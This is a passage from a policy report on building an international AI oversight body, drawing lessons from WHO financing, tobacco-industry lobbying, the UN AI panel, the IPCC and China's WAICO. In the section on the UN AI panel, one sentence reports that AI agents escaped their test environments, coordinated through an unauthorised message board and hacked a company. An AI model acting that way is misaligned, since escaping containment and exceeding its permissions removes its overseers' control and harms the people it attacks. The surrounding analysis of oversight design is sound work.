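| Management and support to countries | $1,350m | $1,167m | 86% |

The best-funded priority was the one that attracted the most earmarked money. WHO cannot move a donor's grant for one disease to an underfunded programme, so it used fees and other flexible money to fill the gaps, but it did not have enough.

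These figures are good evidence that donors can override the Assembly's priorities, but weaker evidence that this does harm. WHO had yet to allocate another $383 million. Donors also gave about $1.7 billion to a separate budget for emergency appeals, so they were willing to pay for crises already under way. Results didn't closely follow funding, either. In March 2025 WHO had only half the money it wanted for helping countries prepare for emergencies, yet it met 86% of its targets there, according to WHO's *Executive Overview*. It met 47% of its targets for access to essential health services, which had more money than planned. Some targets may have been easier than others.

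Donors have a fair reason to earmark, since a parliament that votes money for polio wants to know that WHO spent it on polio. But each government can keep control of its own grant while hoping that the others will give without restrictions, and if all do this, nobody pays for the less popular work. The Center for Global Development's *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79* (2026) blames member states for limiting how WHO can spend its money, noting that the most tightly restricted funds have grown to 91% of voluntary contributions, although WHO has long asked for fewer restrictions.

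### The plan to raise fees

In 2022 members agreed to raise assessed contributions, the fees they pay to WHO, in steps until they cover half of the base budget, which pays for WHO's regular work, by 2030–31. Members have since approved two increases of 20%, the second in May 2025 (WHO (2025)). Fees covered only 17% of the base budget in 2024–25. WHO had expected $1,148 million in fees for those two years but cut its forecast to $887 million once it stopped expecting American payments.

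The target is a share of the budget, so WHO can also move closer to it by cutting its budget. Members eventually approved $4.2 billion for 2026–27 instead of the $5.3 billion first planned, which reduced half the budget from $2.65 billion to $2.1 billion.

Members will decide on the next increase in May 2027. China, which now pays the largest fee, may resist. Before the second increase, it argued that members had reached "no consensus" on any rise after the first, according to Devex's *WHO pleads for 20% funding increase as some countries push back*. Sassmannshausen (2026) reported in *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding, But Policymakers Push Back* that Germany plans to pay slightly more in fees while cutting its other spending on global health.

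### The American exit

President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. HHS's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) gives the official reasons as WHO's handling of Covid-19, its failure to reform, and its lack of independence from the "inappropriate political influence of WHO member states". The United States stopped paying WHO, recalled its staff and declared the exit complete on 22 January 2026.

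WHO's constitution has no procedure for leaving. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on a year's notice if it first paid what it owed for the current financial year. It now owes $278 million and refuses to pay, according to CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt*, so WHO regards the exit as incomplete. In May 2026 members agreed to suspend the American vote from May 2027 unless the United States pays, as Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's* (2026) reported, but this penalty is weak because the United States no longer attends.

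The missing fees hurt WHO more than their size suggests because they were among its few flexible funds. In March 2025 the base budget had a nominal gap of $210 million, but WHO was $581 million short of what it needed for its staff and activities, mainly because donors had tied so much of the remaining money to particular purposes. When one large payer leaves, the organisation therefore depends more on the conditions the other donors set.

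*WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that 2,507 staff had left WHO by March 2026 and that WHO had abolished 1,232 posts. WHO cut its headquarters from 67 departments to 36 and gave up scientific leadership of some clinical trials on tuberculosis and newborn health. Its emergency reserve fell below $20 million, against a target of $100 million, while Ebola was spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. WHO also reports that 66% of countries had disruptions in disease surveillance. The United States' exit from WHO does not explain all of this, because the United States and other donors were cutting their direct aid to poor countries at the same time.

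Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus said WHO would have suffered a worse shock without the higher fees, according to PINA's *Global health systems at risk as funding cuts bite, warns WHO* (2026). In September 2026, he denied that WHO was in crisis and said no new wave of cuts was coming, the Russian news agency RIA Novosti reported.

So far, the US withdrawal has weakened WHO without visibly giving the United States more control over it. In May 2025, while the United States was preparing to leave, the other members raised their own fees and adopted a new pandemic treaty. At the OPCW in 2002, by contrast, the United States only hinted that it would stop paying, kept its vote, and got the director removed. A threat to leave probably works best before a state carries it out, while the other members can still make concessions to keep it from leaving.

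The pressure may return when the state considers rejoining. Seven Soviet-bloc countries walked out of WHO in 1949 and 1950, and the Assembly later let them return if they paid a fraction of their unpaid fees. Governments may be leaving Washington the same option. At the February 2026 meeting of WHO's Executive Board, only Israel commented on the American exit, according to Ahram Online's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026).

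Finding another rich donor, such as China, would not remove the problem, because WHO would then depend on a different great power. In May 2025, China promised WHO an extra $500 million over five years, but 林 (2026), in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*, reported 17 months later that there was no record of any payment. The report comes from an outlet in Taiwan, which China keeps out of WHO, so it may not be neutral. However, The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) also reported that China's voluntary donations stayed low in 2025.

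An AI treaty could limit the damage from a state's withdrawal by capping any one state's share of the fees and making members pay two years in advance. A state that left would already have paid its fees for the next two years, which would give the others time to adjust.

### How tobacco companies worked inside WHO

Companies have no vote in the Assembly, but the tobacco industry found other ways to influence WHO. In 1999 Gro Harlem Brundtland, then Director-General, asked a committee of experts to search the industry's internal documents, which American lawsuits had made public. The committee reported in *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000) that the companies had worked for many years to subvert WHO's efforts against smoking.

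One plan dates from late 1988, when senior executives met in Boca Raton, Florida. CorpWatch's *Cigarette Firms Tried to Foil WHO, Say Investigators* quotes a memo about it by Geoffrey Bible, later chairman of Philip Morris, who wanted to "reorient" WHO's activities. The company also owned food businesses, and Bible suggested using them to help governments with their food problems, to give the company more standing with those governments against WHO.

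Tobacco companies placed their own consultants in WHO positions and lobbied delegates from developing countries to resist anti-tobacco resolutions, according to CBS News' *WHO Slams Big Tobacco's Global Tactics*. Tobacco in Australia's *The mechanisms of influence* describes how they also tried to move WHO's money to other health problems and worked through the World Bank and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Some of the lobbying came from the International Tobacco Growers' Association, which spoke for farmers in poor countries but was funded by cigarette companies.

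The tobacco industry could also seek influence through scientific meetings. *WHO says tobacco industry “used” institute to undermine its policies* (2001), in the medical journal BMJ, reports WHO's allegation that tobacco companies helped pay for a symposium on smoking at the International Life Sciences Institute and tried to influence the topics at another. A delegate reading the results might not have known who paid for the discussion.

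David Davies, a vice-president of Philip Morris, replied that none of the documents showed that the company had obstructed WHO's work. He admitted that it had probably been "too aggressive" in the past, according to Swissinfo's *WHO takes on tobacco firms in battle against smoking*. The documents are strong evidence of what the companies planned and paid for, because executives wrote them for one another, but they are weaker evidence of how much WHO's decisions changed. The committee raised "serious questions" about those changes without claiming proof.

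### Shutting the industry out

Article 5.3 of the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty negotiated under WHO that took effect in 2005, requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". Guidelines from 2008 are based on the premise that the industry's interests and those of public health cannot be reconciled. They advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when regulation requires it, and to do so openly. They also advise governments to refuse partnerships and voluntary agreements with the industry and to keep people with tobacco interests off policymaking bodies. The same advice applies to state-owned tobacco companies.

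The treaty's members have enforced this strictly at their own meetings. In 2014 they refused observer status to Interpol, the international police organisation, which had accepted €15 million from Philip Morris International. Governments comply less consistently at home, since the guidelines are not binding and nobody inspects them for contact with lobbyists. In 2017 Reuters published internal Philip Morris International documents that described the company's campaign to influence delegates to the treaty's meetings. Campaign groups compile an index of industry interference, and in 2023 more countries had got worse than had improved. The scores rely on public records, though the groups are not neutral.

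China is the hardest case, because its government owns the world's largest cigarette maker. An AI treaty would face the same problem wherever a government owns shares in a developer or treats one as a national asset, because excluding the company would mean excluding part of the state.

### The 2016 rules for everyone else

WHO cannot shun every industry in this way, because it needs drug companies to make vaccines. The World Health Assembly's *Framework of engagement with non-State actors* (2016), adopted by WHO's members, covers companies, foundations, campaign groups and universities. Before working with one of them, staff must find out who owns and funds it and weigh the risks. According to WHO, a specialised unit does these checks and reports every year to the governing bodies, and a committee of the Executive Board monitors the system. WHO also keeps a public register of the groups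 it works with. Individual experts must declare their interests under separate rules.

WHO bars tobacco and arms companies altogether. Its *Framework on engagement with non-State actors* (2018) explains that the tobacco ban also covers groups that the industry funds or that have tobacco companies as members. This prevents tobacco companies from working through institutes and associations, as they did in the past.

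The framework's defenders wanted to keep WHO open to outsiders. The Netherlands, speaking for the European Union, said WHO had to be able to work with many kinds of groups, and India said the rules neither encouraged nor discouraged such work, according to IP-Watch's *WHA Gets First UN Framework Managing Non-State Actors* (2016). The drug industry's association, IFPMA (2016), asked for exceptions in emergencies and a regular review in case the rules became a barrier.

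Critics thought the rules were too loose. A commentary published by G2H2, a network of health campaigners, objected that the rules set clear limits only for the tobacco and arms industries. For other companies whose activities damage health, WHO promises only "particular caution". Third World Network pointed out that the department dealing with an outside group makes the first assessment and can choose a simplified check if it considers the risk low. The people who want a partnership may therefore decide how closely WHO examines it.

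The framework also does little to limit WHO's dependence on an approved donor. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the company that makes the obesity drug Wegovy. WHO issued guidance on drugs of that type in the same year that the foundation promised its $57 million. Nothing suggests that the pledge influenced the guidance, and the framework requires a foundation to make its decisions independently of any company. But outsiders will find that independence hard to judge when the foundation's wealth depends on the company's sales.

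AI could produce many donors of this kind. International Health Policies' *IHP news 907* (2026) reports that some people in global health finance already expect an "AI philanthropy wave". If a foundation whose endowment consists of shares in an AI developer offers money to an AI inspectorate, the inspectorate should treat the offer as coming from that developer.

### What an AI body could keep apart

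An AI body could not copy the tobacco rule in full. Health officials can measure the tar in a cigarette or count lung cancer deaths without a tobacco company's help. AI inspectors would need the developers' help, so WHO's relationship with drug companies is a closer comparison.

| Link to companies | Can a treaty cut it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Yes | States pay the core budget, and any levy on companies follows a fixed formula |
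| Votes | Formally | Companies get no seats, though a government may still speak for them |
| Appointments | Mostly | An independent panel selects staff, who sell their shares in developers and wait before joining one |
| Technical access | No | Developers must open their models to the body's own testers |

WHO's flu programme offers a model for the levy. Companies that use WHO's network of flu laboratories pay an annual contribution under an agreed formula, instead of picking projects to support. The scheme has raised more than $350 million for work in over 80 countries. There are still disputes about money. In November 2026 the drug industry demanded an audit of the programme, according to International Health Policies, though this is a much smaller demand than choosing what the money is for.

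Rules on appointments would limit the expertise available to an AI body. Many of the engineers who know frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and a strict ban on hiring people with that background would exclude them all. The body could instead hire former employees but keep them off cases that involve their old employer.

Technical access is the hardest problem, because a developer that can withdraw it has the same kind of power over an AI body that a large donor has over WHO. If access is voluntary, inspectors may soften a report to keep access to the next model. The treaty could require each government to make access a condition of operating a large model in its territory, with automatic penalties for developers that refuse. The developer's engineers could help the inspectors but should not choose the tests or edit the findings. The body could ask a second team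 with no ties to the developer to repeat the tests from the start for the most important results.

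## The United Nations AI panel and the calls for a convention

The United Nations already has two AI bodies, but neither has a treaty, a budget or powers of its own. The General Assembly, in which each of the UN's 193 members has one vote, created both on 26 August 2025. One is a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI, and the other is an annual meeting to discuss it, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel still matters for an AI treaty because inspectors will need scientists they can trust if they are to avoid relying on developers for facts, and governments might well start with the panel's members.

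### How the panel's members get their seats

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has 40 members, who serve for three years. Under the founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General invites applications, considers government nominees, and recommends 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. The list must balance regions and genders. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, such as an employer, and UN staff cannot serve.

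Under the strict nationality limit, the United States and China can have at most four of the 40 seats between them, even though they dominate AI computing. The limit on affiliations is looser because it applies to each company separately, so eight developers could hold 16 seats if their employees came from enough countries. The first members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington.

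All members serve "in their personal capacity", so they speak for themselves and not for a government or an employer. A member who returns to a ministry or a laboratory after each meeting may find that difficult. Candidates must therefore disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their judgement, and must keep doing so while they serve. But the resolution does not list the interests that disqualify a candidate or require the UN to publish the disclosures. The Seabed Authority's experts, by contrast, must not have a financial interest in mining.

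The funding rules leave a larger gap. UN staff support the panel from existing resources, and the resolution encourages states, companies and foundations to contribute more, for instance by paying travel costs for people from developing countries. The UN must make these gifts public. The resolution does not bar AI developers from giving, limit how much they give or forbid them from attaching conditions, so a developer could help pay for an assessment of its own products as long as the gift was disclosed.

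The Secretary-General has the most influence over who sits on the panel. António Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will draw up the next list, due in 2029, if the Assembly keeps the panel and its procedure. The United States and China each have only one vote in the Assembly, but each can veto a candidate for Secretary-General, so they may be able to influence the person who picks the scientists. An AI treaty could avoid this by having a committee of scientific academies draw up the list.

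### The vote on the first members

The Assembly had created the panel without a vote, but when it appointed the members on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 in favour and 2 against, the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

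Under a consensus rule like the one at the World Trade Organization, the American objection alone would have left the panel without members.

Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. Its delegate said this person had close links to Russian state institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not oppose one name without opposing the other 39. That rule prevents governments from targeting individual scientists, but it also protects a candidate with a real conflict of interest. A separate ethics committee could examine such complaints before the list reached the Assembly.

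### Line-by-line approval at the climate panel

Governments have much more say over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN's weather and environment agencies set up in 1988. Its 195 member states nominate scientists and elect a bureau, which chooses the authors. The authors write a long report that other experts and governments review.

In the last and most political step, delegates meet the lead authors for a week or more to go line by line through the Summary for Policymakers, the short version that most ministers read. A sentence stays only if no government maintains an objection. The authors can refuse wording that contradicts the full report, so governments can soften or delete a finding more easily than they can invent one. Delegates accept the long chapters as a whole.

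In Berlin in 2014, for example, governments removed several figures that showed how emissions had grown in countries grouped by income. Some developing countries feared that others would use the figures in climate negotiations to demand emissions cuts from them. The figures remained in the underlying report, where few politicians would have looked for them.

In return for this loss, the IPCC gets summaries that governments have approved line by line. It is hard for a minister to dismiss a summary as foreign propaganda after sending a delegation to approve it. Still, in December 2018 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" an IPCC report whose summary governments had approved two months earlier. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC.

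The AI panel publishes without asking governments for approval. Its co-chairs hear the Assembly's views up to twice a year, but the scientists do not have to change anything in response. This makes the panel much faster than the IPCC, whose last full assessment took about eight years. The AI panel presented a preliminary report on 6 July 2026, less than five months after its members took office. The report warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

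The panel has also been able to describe a company's failures. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that in September the panel published a brief on how AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Under the IPCC's procedure, the United States could have objected to any sentence in the summary about an American company, although there is no way to know whether it would have. But no government has endorsed the brief, which makes it easier for governments to ignore.

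Because governments don't check the text, a lot depends on the panel's own procedures. After the vote in February, Britain's delegate urged the members to agree how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they decided. The panel's reports must not prescribe policy, but its members may. At the Security Council in September, Yoshua Bengio, one of the co-chairs, called for frontier AI to be licensed (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He was entitled to give a personal opinion, but governments that suspect the panel of wanting regulation might not distinguish his view from the panel's.

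An AI treaty could combine the two methods by letting scientists publish their findings first and then asking governments to adopt a separate response. No government could then delete a finding, and any government that disputed one would have to do so in public.

### What the Geneva meeting produced

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and people from more than 1,000 other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave governments two hours for speeches in the main hall and companies, campaigners and academics one hour. The organisers had also invited states and outside groups to apply to co-chair the thematic sessions, according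 to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*. Companies could therefore speak and might co-chair a session, but the Dialogue made no decisions for them to influence.

The co-chairs, ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, released the resulting 18-page summary on 8 September. It names four areas of "emerging convergence". According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the first is AI's promise for development, if countries build their own capacity and weigh the risks, and the second is the persistent gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) also identifies the protection of children as a prominent theme. Few governments would object to any of this. Because the co-chairs wrote the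 summary, no government could block it, but none has promised to act on it.

Neither UN body could bind anyone, even if all its participants agreed. The UN Charter lets the General Assembly make recommendations to states but gives it binding authority only over the UN's internal affairs, such as the budget, so it could not give either body power over AI developers. The resolution describes the Dialogue as a "platform to discuss". It also limits both bodies to civilian AI, so a model that helps to plan a military operation is outside their remit, even if the same model writes software for a bank.

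The next Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, may be harder because its co-chairs must consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which will give states a text to dispute. The resolution sets no voting rule for this, so a few objectors may be able to remove the text's substance. The Assembly can then decide whether to continue both bodies when it reviews them in its session that starts in September 2027.

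### The Security Council meeting

The Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member. It held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI on 23 September 2026, but the meeting ended without one. France, which held the presidency that month, argued that AI fell within the Council's remit because it makes the knowledge needed for cyber, biological and chemical attacks easier to obtain.

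Three of the four invited speakers ran American AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that all countries could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, along with ways to verify commitments and common tests for dangerous models. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face wanted to require companies to share complete records of what their AI agents did. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports both proposals. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

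Developers' requests for outside rules are encouraging, but the Council heard from three companies while most UN members had no seat on it. The industry is also divided. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) notes that the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full speed.

Governments disagreed mainly about who should decide. France asked states to write rules together within the UN. Russia replied that each country should set its own controls, and that any dialogue should be between governments and be based on consensus, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language service. China, which had founded its own AI organisation in July, called for shared global governance, while the United States rejected international controls, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

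A Security Council resolution would be the quickest way to bind every state. But the five permanent members could use their vetoes to exempt themselves, and two of them, the United States and China, are home to almost all frontier developers.

### What governments proposed

Two days before the Council met, Finland and Norway published a declaration, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its first signatories were the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration asks companies to accept pre-release testing and independent evaluation. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

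The declaration does not specify how this institution would vote, who would pay for it or who would appoint its staff. This omission matters because, under the threshold clause, somebody has to determine that a model has crossed the threshold. If the model's developer makes that judgement, it also decides when governments meet. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) reported that the United States and China had not signed.

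On 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked the Assembly to consider a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He also suggested an AI institution with some of the functions of the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards, and the IAEA. According to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026), he thought it was too late to call for a halt and wanted every state to have a meaningful stake, not just those with the best models or the most money. That is an argument against weighting votes by money or computing power alone, though he proposed no alternative formula.

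France took a different approach and asked companies to sign alongside governments. On 9 November, nine states and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Google, Meta and the Chinese developers were not among the first signatories. The developers that signed promised to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down models under their control. They also promised to support independent evaluation, but only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which lets a company argue that what it already does is enough. Because companies usually find a promise easier to keep when they have helped to write it, a treaty body could take their advice without letting them sign.

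Guterres made the UN's own proposal on 23 November, at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants member states to develop a framework within a year and set up independent, credible oversight. The framework would include shared safety measures, common testing approaches, transparency requirements and help for countries that cannot carry these out, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Guterres did not say who would appoint the overseers or what would make them independent. He asked states to begin discussions, so whether the framework would be a treaty remains open.

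The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados, made a more concrete proposal. She wanted any government that buys access to a model to get, as a condition of the sale, a "kill switch" to cut off that access in an emergency. A small state could use the switch without having to win a vote. It would protect the state from a model running on its own networks but not from one that someone else was using to attack it. Developers might also refuse to sell on these terms to a market as small as Barbados, which is a reason for small states to demand them together.

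A week later Britain announced a plan that bypasses the UN. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, wrote that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20, made up of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, includes both the United States and China, which the Finnish-Norwegian declaration lacked.

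But the G20 has no treaty or permanent staff, and it decides by consensus rather than by vote, so either of those two could block the compact. The host also has unusual power. President Trump said in 2025 that South Africa would not be invited to the 2026 summit, which the United States is hosting. A body whose members can be excluded this way would be poorly suited to hosting an inspectorate, though it might be a good place for the main AI powers to settle what they could accept.

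### Principles first, protocols later

Singapore's proposal has a well-tested model in the framework convention. States first agree on a broad aim, general duties such as sharing data, and a set of organs that usually includes a plenary, a secretariat and a scientific committee. They add binding limits later in protocols, which are separate treaties that each member can join or refuse. The first step requires little of governments, so many will take it. Regular meetings and better evidence are then meant to make it easier to agree on binding limits.

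The time this takes has varied a great deal.

| Subject | Convention adopted | First protocol to add limits or controls | Protocol took effect | Years from start to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | 1985 | 1987 | 1989 | 4 |
| Air pollution across borders | 1979 | 1985 | 1987 | 8 |
| Climate change | 1992 | 1997 | 2005 | 13 |
| Tobacco | 2003 | 2012 | 2018 | 15 |

The tobacco convention itself contained binding duties, so its record is better than the last column suggests. Still, even the quickest case took nearly as long as the time since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it was helped by companies that had substitutes to sell.

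The climate convention also shows the danger of postponing a decision on voting rules. The 1992 treaty left its plenary to adopt a voting rule by consensus. Members never agreed on one because some oil producers and other countries would not accept majority voting on important matters, so they have worked by consensus ever since. At Cancún in 2010, the Mexican chair declared a consensus over Bolivia's objection, which got the decision through but left the chair to judge when an objection counts. Mexico and Papua New Guinea proposed a voting rule the next year, without success. If an AI convention postponed its voting rule in the same way, any member could keep its veto by refusing to agree to a different rule.

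The conditions for a protocol to take effect can also give one state a veto. The Kyoto Protocol, which set the first binding limits on greenhouse gases, needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrial countries that together produced 55% of that group's emissions in 1990. The United States, which had produced 36% of those emissions, decided in 2001 not to ratify. Russia had produced 17%, and without it the remaining industrial countries could reach only 47%, so Russia could decide alone whether the protocol took effect. It ratified in late 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry to the World Trade Organization.

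A similar rule would work worse for AI. If a protocol needed ratification by countries with 55% of the world's AI computing capacity, the United States could block it alone because it holds three-quarters of that capacity. The protocol could instead take effect after a fixed number of ratifications, but it might then bind only countries without frontier developers. The IAEA's founders compromised by requiring ratification by any three of five named powers. This would be harder for AI, which has only two leading powers, though the founders of an AI body could also name the countries that supply essential chips and equipment.

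Supporters of the method can fairly answer that a slow treaty is better than none, and that the Senate approved the 1992 climate convention within months but would never have approved Kyoto. Governments could shorten the wait by negotiating the first AI protocol at the same time as the convention. They could also let a qualified majority tighten technical limits without a new round of ratifications, as the ozone treaty does.

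### The American objection and the case for universal membership

The United States opposes UN control of AI in principle. Its delegate told the Assembly in February that the panel and the Dialogue were "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". In the US view, the UN should keep to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and added that rapid progress was no reason to pause. The administration prefers voluntary commitments, and in September President Trump brought together technology executives to sign an agreement based mainly on self-regulation.

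This is exaggerated as a description of the two existing bodies, since neither can regulate anything. The United States had also let the resolution pass without a vote in 2025. It is more reasonable as a forecast, since the IPCC published its first report in 1990 and governments signed a climate convention two years later. The Americans can also point out that a majority in the Assembly could impose costs on an industry that most member states do not have.

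One argument for including every country is that many now have no say in how AI is governed. Guterres noted in Barbados that 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue, about two-thirds of those present, had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. He argues that only the UN, where the whole world has a seat, has the legitimacy to lead. Mottley said small states often get no chance to shape rules that affect them.

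There are also practical reasons. A developer could move its computers to a country outside the treaty, as The Metals Company turned to the United States to avoid the Seabed Authority. Countries with no AI industry also have evidence that developers lack. In a brief published the day before the Barbados summit, the UN panel recommended that countries test systems in their own languages, because models can be less safe in many of them, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. An inspectorate that tested only in English and Chinese could miss these failures.

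Wide membership makes it difficult to get beyond the lowest common denominator, according to the Center on International Cooperation. That difficulty comes partly from the decision rule. The Assembly appointed the panel over American opposition because it could decide by vote. A convention could admit every state and still protect the few with frontier developers by counting them as a separate group in a double majority like the ozone treaty's. This would answer the complaint that states with nothing at stake could outvote the United States, but it would not satisfy Kratsios, who objects to global governance whatever its voting rules.

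## The World AI Cooperation Organization

The United States objects to global governance of AI, but China has founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) to promote it. Unlike the UN's AI panel and Dialogue, WAICO has its own treaty and will have its own budget and staff. Its members will vote as equals, although China proposed the organisation, led the preparations and will host it in Shanghai.

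### From proposal to ratification

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). India's World traces the idea to China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which China followed a year later with a plan to help developing countries acquire AI infrastructure and expertise. Xi Jinping promoted the proposal at a summit of Pacific Rim economies in November 2025. By June 2026 China was speeding up its preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

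On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

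*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese technical standards, lists 37 countries that had joined. Sixteen are in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Georgia and Serbia). The United States, India, Japan and every European Union member are absent from the list. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries have nearly half of the world's population, but the true share is about 40%, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of those people.

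China's Foreign Ministry said on 9 November that the organisation had 38 founding members, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The ministry uses "founding members" to mean states that have signed the agreement, which takes effect only after three states have ratified it. China became the first to do so when its legislature approved a one-sentence decision on 6 November. Two more ratifications were needed, and the ministry still described the organisation as in preparation.

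### A council of everyone

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has summarised the agreement article by article. Article 2 sets broad purposes, such as making AI available to all, narrowing the gap between countries, and dealing with risks together. Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI and tasks it with matching members that need AI with members that can supply it, helping members build skills, aligning their rules and technical standards, encouraging open-source development, and supporting the UN's work on AI.

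Article 5 creates only two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. Despite its name, the Council works like the plenary of other treaty bodies. It makes decisions at plenary sessions, which two-thirds of all member states must attend. WAICO therefore has no smaller body in which a few states hold reserved seats. But between the annual sessions, only the Secretariat, which carries out the Council's decisions from Shanghai, is automatically in charge.

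The Council can set up subsidiary bodies, so it could create a committee to supervise the staff when the Council is not meeting. A seat on that committee might give a country far more influence than a vote in the plenary. If the Council gave China a permanent seat as the host country, China would gain an advantage that the agreement does not provide.

The Council also elects a chair, with "due regard to equitable geographical distribution". Magliveras notes that the agreement does not define the chair's powers, which the Council will presumably do in its rules of procedure. These powers could be considerable because members may vote only when they cannot reach consensus "after every effort has been exhausted", a phrase that sets no deadline. The chair could try to block a proposal by repeatedly asking for more consultations, or help it pass by calling a vote early. The OPCW's 24-hour delay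 is cruder but leaves the chair much less discretion.

### How many votes carry a decision

Once the Council does vote, Article 7 requires two-thirds of the members present and voting. In an organisation of 29 members, the quorum would be 20 (two-thirds of 29, rounded up), so a proposal would need 14 votes if all 20 voted. Magliveras calculates that 13 would be enough, but that would be true only if at least one of the 20 abstained.

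| Members | Quorum | Yes votes needed if only a quorum attends and all vote | Yes votes needed if every member votes | No votes that block if every member votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Eighteen of the 38 members, fewer than half, can therefore make a decision for the whole organisation. Abstentions further reduce the number of votes needed. If 26 members attend and eight abstain, 12 yes votes are enough.

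Opponents of a proposal can also help it pass by staying away. Suppose 18 of the 38 members support a new technical standard and 20 oppose it. If everyone attends, the proposal fails with 18 votes to 20. If 12 opponents stay away, the remaining 26 members still make a quorum, and the proposal passes by 18 votes to 8. If a thirteenth stays away, the Council has no quorum and cannot decide anything. An opponent that cannot count on 12 others to stay away should therefore attend and vote no.

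China has one vote, like every other member, and no veto. If all 38 members vote, China needs 25 other members to pass a proposal and 12 to block one. The United States, by contrast, can block an IMF amendment on its own.

### The first three members

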